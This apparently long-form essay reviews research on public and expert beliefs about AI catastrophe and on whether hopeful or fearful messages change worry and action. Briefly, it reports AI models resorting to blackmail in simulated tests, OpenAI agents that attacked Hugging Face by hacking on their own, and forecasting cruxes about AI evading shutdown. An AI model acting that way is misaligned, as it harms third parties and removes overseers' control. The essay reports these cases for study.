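Alexander divided people by how much they knew, but not by how worried they were. In his data, another commenter found four people who gave the highest possible score to the claims that human-level AI would arrive by 2100, that it would turn hostile, and that it would defeat humanity. Yet all four rated their concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. They may have been joking or expected somebody to prevent the disaster, since at least one of the questions asked people to assume that nobody tried.

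### Frightening articles and cheerful headlines

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms, such as "the model thinks". They found little or no effect. To check that reading could change anyone's views at all, they gave a fifth group a "Doomsday" packet containing a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report of simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

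Hou and colleagues analysed the answers of 97 people with no background in computing who read this packet. The table compares their average changes on five-point scales with those of four groups who read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems.

| Question | Doomsday readers | The four other groups |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
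| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first two rows show that reading alarming articles in one sitting made people think worse of AI and of efforts to test it. The apparent slight drop in fear of losing control in the third row may be due to Hou and colleagues asking different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with, while the later ones included whether humans might become unable to switch AI off.

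Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. The packet therefore probably made people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers and called the result inconclusive. They didn't divide the group by how worried its members had been at the start.

Another test without a control group found a larger change in p(doom). The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about the danger, showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video about it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. The published summary breaks the results down by sex, education and country, but not by how worried people were beforehand.

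The largest experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

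The article focuses on the alarming headlines and gives no figure for whether the positive ones lowered concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so someone else could calculate it. But that would test the effect of good news about AI in general, not of a reason to think catastrophe unlikely. The participants were members of the public, and the article doesn't report results for worried people.

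Promises of great benefits can also fail because people don't believe them. In July and August 2026, focus groups of liberals and conservatives used dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants didn't believe a "techno-optimistic" script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or the claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

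Engagious was looking for the best case for regulation and wrote the optimistic script as the opposing argument, so it had little reason to make that script strong. Engagious gives no figures. The script also described what AI could achieve if all went well, so we can infer little from its failure about how people would respond to evidence that developers can control AI.

The focus groups responded much more to an actual incident than to warnings. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced them with the story of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them. Engagious changed other parts of the script too,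 so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

The same may hold for reassurance. Hearing that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor safety tests might calm people more than a promise that companies will be careful. This would be easy to test on worried people, whom Engagious didn't treat as a separate group.

### What people say when they reject the danger

One way to look for reassuring arguments is to ask unworried people why they aren't worried. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. A person could give more than one reason.

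The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others named climate change. About 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, often without explaining why, and 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet. Another 9% said that humans would keep AI under control, and 9% mentioned its benefits. About 5% thought AI couldn't do such harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

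Few of these reasons would help a worried person. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent hasn't given a reason to think AI is safe. "Not yet" was more comforting in 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, than it is now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. Some people who said AI would stay under control believed that it can only do what someone has programmed it to do, which isn't how language models work.

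The more careful arguments for a good outcome hardly appear in the answers. Most unworried members of the public don't seem to have weighed the case for catastrophe and found a flaw in it. Rethink Priorities warns that they may not know why they disagree, since people often make up reasons for a view they already hold. The researchers didn't sort the comments of those who agreed with the statement, so we can't learn from the study what worried people think or which reasons they have already considered and rejected.

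### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken people who already fear an AI catastrophe, given a random half of them an argument for a good outcome, and compared the two halves. Experiments on specialists have also mostly tested warnings rather than reassurance. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of three warnings about technology or a neutral article.

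Existing data can't easily fill this gap. Grace and Young published their participants' answers, so anyone could pick out those who began with a high p(doom) and see whether it fell after they read the counterarguments. But a fall would not by itself show that the counterarguments worked, because people who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a lower one the next time, even if they read nothing in between. Suppose a hundred people all think the risk is about 20%, but use a slider so carelessly that half of them say 10% and half say 30%. If a researcher studies only those who said 30%, their average will fall to about 20% when they answer again.

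People who are unusually worried when first surveyed tend to report less worry later, even if nobody reassures them. This effect, called regression to the mean, could make a useless message look very effective. Researchers can account for it by identifying the worried people first and then assigning the message at random, because those who don't receive it will regress just as much on average. They would also need to measure distress, since lowering someone's p(doom) might not make them less distressed.

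## What changes the minds of experts and forecasters

In most experiments on the general public, people read a page or two or listened to an hour-long talk. Some experts and forecasters have argued about AI catastrophe for months, and their estimates still differ more than a hundredfold. Their debates are a good test of how much argument alone can change minds, but poor evidence of how worried people respond, because nobody measured how much the subject troubled those taking part.

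In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics said that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other's arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

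### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this second attempt, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had each put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates.

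The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

The forecasts covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than "AI catastrophe" because it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control and billions of people live on.

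| Group | Median before (%) | Median after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Concerned | 25 | 20 | 28.4 | 23.8 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics caused less of the concerned group's 5-point fall than it might appear. Three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The last had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and so may have been no more hopeful that humans would stay in control.

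Each side understood the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' account of the case for worry closely matched what the concerned group wrote, and vice versa. It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in one, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to count either way.

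### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each one, a forecaster said how likely the event was (c) and what their p(doom) would be if it happened (p_yes). Their p(doom) if it didn't happen (p_no) then follows from their present estimate (p), because the two possibilities have to average out to it:

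p = c × p_yes + (1 − c) × p_no

The simplest score for a crux is the average size of the change it would cause:

expected change = c × |p_yes − p| + (1 − c) × |p_no − p|

Suppose Dana's p(doom) is 15%, and she sees a 30% chance that by 2030 independent testers will find an AI able to copy itself and resist being shut down. If she would raise her p(doom) to 29% if they do, she has to lower it to 9% if they don't, since 0.3 × 29 + 0.7 × 9 = 15. On average, her estimate will move 8.4 points in one direction or the other (0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6), which makes this a strong crux for her.

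A more dramatic event can be a much weaker crux. If an event with a 1% chance of happening would raise Dana's estimate from 15% to 60%, her expected change is only 0.9 percentage points, because the event almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely change her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth watching for but unlikely to settle an argument.

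The institute used a logarithmic version of this score, on the grounds that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%:

value of information = c × D(p_yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(p_no, p)

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D measures how much better the new probability q would predict the outcome than the old probability p, if q is right. To make the scores easier to read, Rosenberg and colleagues divided each one by the score of a perfect crux, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale, Dana's crux would score about 7%. In the real project, the median concerned participant's best crux scored about 5%, and the median sceptic's about 10%. Many cruxes scored zero. For example, in the data published by the Forecasting Research Institute as *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic under the alias Eve gives a 15% chance to a set of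 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks but keeps her p(doom) at 3% whether or not they happen.

### One point out of twenty

The institute also scored how much each crux would narrow a disagreement, since a crux can matter to two people without bringing their views closer together. The highest-scoring crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

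For this question, the middle pair among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will hardly move, so the gap will widen to about 30.3 points. If it doesn't, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to 19.2. Their combined forecast gives the finding a 22% chance, so the average gap afterwards is:

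0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is about 1 point less than before (1.2 by the institute's logarithmic measure). The two sides would probably converge a little because the concerned side had relaxed after nothing alarming happened, not because both sides had moved toward each other.

Any question about 2030 could change minds only so much, because the years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100, and a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect it to move far. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, her estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1%.

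The two groups also cared about different cruxes. The table shows how likely the median member of each group thought some of these events were, and what their p(doom) would be if the event happened. Before the groups considered any crux, their median p(doom)s were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance (%) | Concerned: p(doom) if it happens (%) | Sceptics: chance (%) | Sceptics: p(doom) if it happens (%) |
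|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5 | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |

The concerned experts expected to be most reassured by progress on alignment or by researchers they trust changing their minds. Neither would affect the median sceptic. Laws requiring companies to test AI before release, a popular proposal, made no difference to the median member of either group.

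These scores are fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, but they answered one twice, the second time after about an hour's work. It asked about two AI disasters of increasing size before 2030. In the quick version, the disasters would raise the median concerned participant's p(doom) to 37%, but in the slow version they would lower it to 17%, below where it had started.

### Which cruxes have resolved

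Most of the cruxes have deadlines around 2030, and the institute doesn't appear to have announced any official results. Events seem to have settled at least one, which was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, or one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the rules of the crux, a panel must still agree that the AI supplied the key pieces. It probably will, since Alpöge has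 described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%. By their own forecasts, though, one of AI's most impressive achievements so far should change neither group's views much. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

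Another crux is harder to resolve. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents did such hacking when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but stopping one group of agents may not count as disabling the system behind them.

The METR question has a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what avoiding shutdown "in the wild" meant. It could mean only that an AI rents computers from several companies so that one copy can replace another, or it could mean that the AI breaks into secure computing centres, which is far harder. Two people who agreed on this crux in 2023 could still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

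Of the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

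This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. So far, neither group has a better record that could give Dana a sensible reason to side with it.

### Sceptical, but not very reassuring

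Despite their forecast of 0.12%, the sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% against 88%). They expected the consequences to take longer. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

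Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, such as AI halving the human population or making most people's lives miserable. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. For the period before 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics' forecasts should therefore comfort Dana more if she fears for her daughter's life than if she fears for humanity's distant future. Someone who quotes her the 0.12% without mentioning the 7.6% may reassure her only until she looks up the source.

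### Tool or agent

The adversarial collaboration involved 22 carefully chosen people. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

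The table gives each group's average agreement with some common objections and beliefs, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
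| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and safety researchers disagree most about whether the risks are overstated in general, and next most about the off switch. Many academics accept the off switch as an argument for a good outcome, but safety researchers overwhelmingly reject it, so it would probably do little to reassure a worried person who has read their work. The two groups differ surprisingly little on self-preservation. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and one or two different people could have changed their averages noticeably.

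Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew such ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

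Not knowing the research may explain some people's scepticism, as Field suggests, but the correlations are weak. The strongest correlation between familiarity and these beliefs was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. The adversarial collaboration counts against Field's suggestion too, since its sceptics studied the case for worry for weeks, could explain it well, and remained sceptical.

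The survey randomly assigned readings to participants, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per reading, which is too few to show what persuades experts. They found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, the most plausible. No reading changed their beliefs by more than chance could explain. In their comments, some complained that the writers had extended a trend line into the future or told a dramatic story without evidence.

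### People who changed their number

Nathan Young, who ran the AI Impacts polls with Katja Grace, wrote that his p(doom) had fallen from about 5% to something like 1% in a couple of years. He thought there would be more time to regulate AI than he had expected, that many companies would share the profits so that none could dominate, and that public dislike of AI would slow it down. He also listed reasons to worry more, including tension between the United States and China.

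A reader asked how all this added up to Young's fall from 5% to 1%, which requires dividing the odds of catastrophe by about 5. Four independent pieces of good news would be enough if each was one and a half times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), but Young's list also included bad news, so he would need more than that. He made no such calculation. He called the change a matter of "vibes", said he had written the piece in about half an hour, and still thought AI was probably a very serious issue.

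The concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 gave similar reasons. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what governments might do. Like Young, they were reassured largely because other people had become worried too. They had concluded that people were more likely to do something about AI, not that it was safe.

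Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the danger moved in the opposite direction, from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% a year later. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), he argued that people who expect to become more frightened once they see powerful AI should be more frightened already. The same reasoning applies to people who expect to feel reassured. If Dana is sure she will feel better about AI in five years because people always adapt, either she has a reason to lower her estimate today or she is only predicting her mood, which is not evidence about the danger.

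Such accounts are useful for finding reasons to test, but they don't show how often those reasons work. People who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't, and they may be wrong about what changed them. The concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration mostly said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks several had lowered their estimates because politicians were paying attention.

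### Why the disagreement lasts

One explanation is that the two sides have different priors, the probabilities they assign before looking at the evidence. The sceptics based theirs on how slowly the world usually changes and on humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group based theirs on the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

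Evidence that is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't should raise a 25% estimate of catastrophe to 40%, but a 0.1% estimate only to 0.2%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and two months of discussion produced nothing close to that strong.

Priors also help explain why opponents' opinions carried so little weight. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people with the same priors must have the same estimate if each knows the other's estimate and that the other is rational. So people who still disagree after comparing estimates must have different priors or doubt each other's reasoning.

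But their priors weren't the only difference, because the same event often moved their forecasts in different directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Both groups were split, and overall ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of how dangerous AI had become.

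The participants also had different standards of evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics thought such arguments seldom hold in a complicated world. This explains why a theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged, while a practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptic's estimate by ten. It also implies that the sceptics should have become more worried since 2023, at least in proportion to where they started, because AI has begun to misbehave outside the laboratory. Nobody appears to have checked this by asking the same 22 people again.

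Group loyalty is the least flattering of the possible explanations. Apart from the economic growth question, which runs to 2070, each side's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. In the 2022 tournament, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the other participants were, as people tend to do when they talk mainly to those who agree with them.

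Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers as a source of information. If forecasters whose judgement you trust become alarmed, they have probably seen something you would find alarming too. That is reasonable, but an observer could not tell it apart from loyalty. The concerned group did say they would become more worried if superforecasters did, but it is easier to trust the other camp's judgement when it moves toward your own view.

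Researchers could separate trust from loyalty by giving both camps the same new argument and telling a random half that it came from the other side. If people rated its reasoning lower only when told this, the result would be hard to explain by priors or standards of evidence. Until someone tries this, different standards of evidence have the most direct support, and different priors are needed to explain why the gap is so large. Loyalty may also contribute, but its effect can't be measured from the forecasts.

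## Whether hope leads to action or to complacency

Several forecasters became less worried in 2023 because governments had begun to take AI seriously. But governments may lose interest if the people pressing them relax. Anyone who wants to reassure a worried audience therefore has to consider how the message will affect people's willingness to act. One prediction is that hope will increase it, and the other is that hope will make people complacent.

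Hope can lead people to do more, because they believe a response can work, or to do less, because the danger looks smaller. Both can happen at once, because in Witte's model the same news can raise efficacy and lower the perceived threat. Suppose Marc tells his campaign group that a senator has agreed to sponsor an AI bill. One volunteer makes more calls because the campaign is finally making progress. Another stays at home because the senator seems to be taking care of the bill.

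### Three articles about the same danger

Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, tested both predictions on the general public. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

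Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article would probably have had a larger effect if readers hadn't found it less credible than the others.

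All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, so feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have been the reason. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but readers found it more credible and were more convinced afterward that regulation would work.

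Roniger also asked readers about a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article increased support for a pause the most. Feeling fear made readers more favourable to a pause, while feeling hope made them less so. Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased readers' intention to read more about AI risk and discuss it with others.

Hope may encourage some actions and discourage others. Someone who has just read that experts are making progress has a reason to back regulators, but less reason to want an emergency stop.

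This is a single experiment with one article for each tone. Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion, so a well-chosen example in one of them could explain some of the results. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and doesn't think the study can support solid recommendations. She also found that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less willing to regulate it, so fear alone isn't enough to make people support a particular remedy.

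The hopeful article still contained a warning about AI catastrophe, so a reader who had never thought about the danger would learn of it along with some comfort. Dana already knows about the danger. Only the comfort would be new to her, and the article might make her less concerned instead of more.

Hope can also lead people to act in favour of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, partly by making people more hopeful. People campaigning for a pause in AI development would not count more support for AI research as success.

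### A contest that extinction lost

Campaigners who want the public to act may do better to talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

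Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

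The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages led them to act. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would lead 11. If readers noticed the difference, the extinction message would lose almost every comparison despite being nearly as effective. The jobs message could also win even if neither message would get any signatures. To find out how many people a message mobilises, researchers would have to show it to one group, show another group no message, and compare the number of signatures from each.

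In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore be the most compelling of 18 and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

These results also concern the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that warnings of extinction did move people in the AI safety community to act, but they regard that community as unusual. A message about jobs wouldn't address the fear that keeps Dana awake, though it might help her indirectly by bringing in other people. A law passed because chatbots had harmed children could require safety tests and independent audits, which would also be useful against a catastrophe. But the researchers concede that a campaign about harm to children could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

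The message can still include catastrophe. In the 2026 focus groups run by Engagious, the most successful case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the attack on Hugging Face, and turned to future catastrophes last.

### Promising to march

Stated willingness is a poor guide to how many people will act. The best evidence comes from research on climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to a control group. In the control group, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 22% signed up for a climate group's newsletter and 19% reported signing a petition. Since signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, many of the promises to march can't have been very firm.

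People did more when the researchers made it easy to act immediately. In the control group, 41% wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, and 49% donated real money to an environmental organisation.

The best message also depended on whether the researchers counted promises or actions. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic increased letter writing the most. It multiplied the odds by 1.27, which would raise the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. A message about keeping America's natural places pure and sacred raised donations the most (d = 0.18). Neither message did best on the broader scores for public or political action, which combined promises with things people did during the survey.

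A message about successful campaigns scored highest on both of those measures. It raised the score for public action, such as sharing information and attending events, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30) and the score for political action by 6 points (d = 0.16). Lead researcher Danielle Goldwert said in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that the message tells people that "collective action has worked in the past, it can work again". It also told them that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others.

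This supports the prediction that hope leads to action, but the hope was about what people can achieve together, not about the climate being in good shape. Follow-up experiments suggested that the belief in collective action and the promise of good feelings each contributed, and worked better together. Among Democrats, who tend to be more worried about climate change, the message also did best, though its effects were slightly smaller (d = 0.26 and 0.11). It is unclear how long the effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later.

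Other techniques sometimes motivate people more than showing them that action works. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 techniques in a sample of 7,624 people. Those that stressed the social relevance of climate news were the most effective at getting people to share it, ahead of those that aimed to convince people that their actions have an impact.

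### When good news makes people relax

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) reports an experiment on whether news of such progress would encourage people to do more. Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

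The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less to help reduce climate change. It didn't give them the greater sense of efficacy that supporters of hopeful messages had predicted. In a separate study of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly associated with both motivation and efficacy, and hope much more weakly.

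The optimistic message therefore left people more complacent than the pessimistic one did. Some of that difference may be because the pessimistic message increased motivation, rather than because the optimistic one reduced it. The optimistic message reported what had already happened to emissions, whereas Goldwert's most successful message described what ordinary people had done and could do again. That may be why one hopeful message reduced motivation and the other increased it.

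*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 people, measured feeling relaxed about the future separately from feeling hopeful. Each extra point of relaxation went with 0.29 points less support for climate policy. One message, written as if by a child in the future, made people 0.14 points less relaxed, which would be expected to raise policy support by only about 0.04 points (0.14 × 0.29). Relaxation may not cause the lower support, because people who don't believe in climate change have little reason to worry about it or to support policies against it.

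Hearing about solutions can also make people take a danger more seriously. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which everyone read the same facts about global warming, followed by either apocalyptic warnings or possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing that global warming was real. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a problem when they think someone can solve it. The finding is useful for persuading sceptics, but people who fear an AI catastrophe already believe the problem exists.

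### Gloom in 63 countries

If relief makes people complacent, frightening them might be a better way to get them to act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 climate messages among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%.

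Participants could also have up to eight real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching through numbers for certain combinations. None of the messages increased the number of trees people planted. The gloomy message reduced it, as did an appeal to work together and an exercise in which people wrote a letter to a child in the future. The messages that reduced planting took the most time, so people may have had less patience left, but some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time. Gloom may also have made planting a few trees seem futile, though that explanation fits the appeal and the letter less well.

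Gloomy messaging also lowered support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. This effect is less likely among worried people, who already believe in the danger. Overall, the messages had small effects on policy support, and the most effective one, the letter to a child, raised it by only 2.6%. Making a message more hopeful or more gloomy is unlikely to get many inactive people to campaign.

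### Hope that leaves something to do

Maria Ojala, the psychologist who studied how Swedish twelve-year-olds cope with climate change, has also compared two kinds of hope. Constructive hope comes from believing that people can do something about a problem, while hope by denial comes from believing that the problem isn't serious.

She surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. In both groups, those with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after she accounted for their values, knowledge, gender and the influence of people around them. Those with more hope by denial did less, though after the same adjustments this result held only for the teenagers. Because these were surveys, it is uncertain whether hope led to action or action led to hope.

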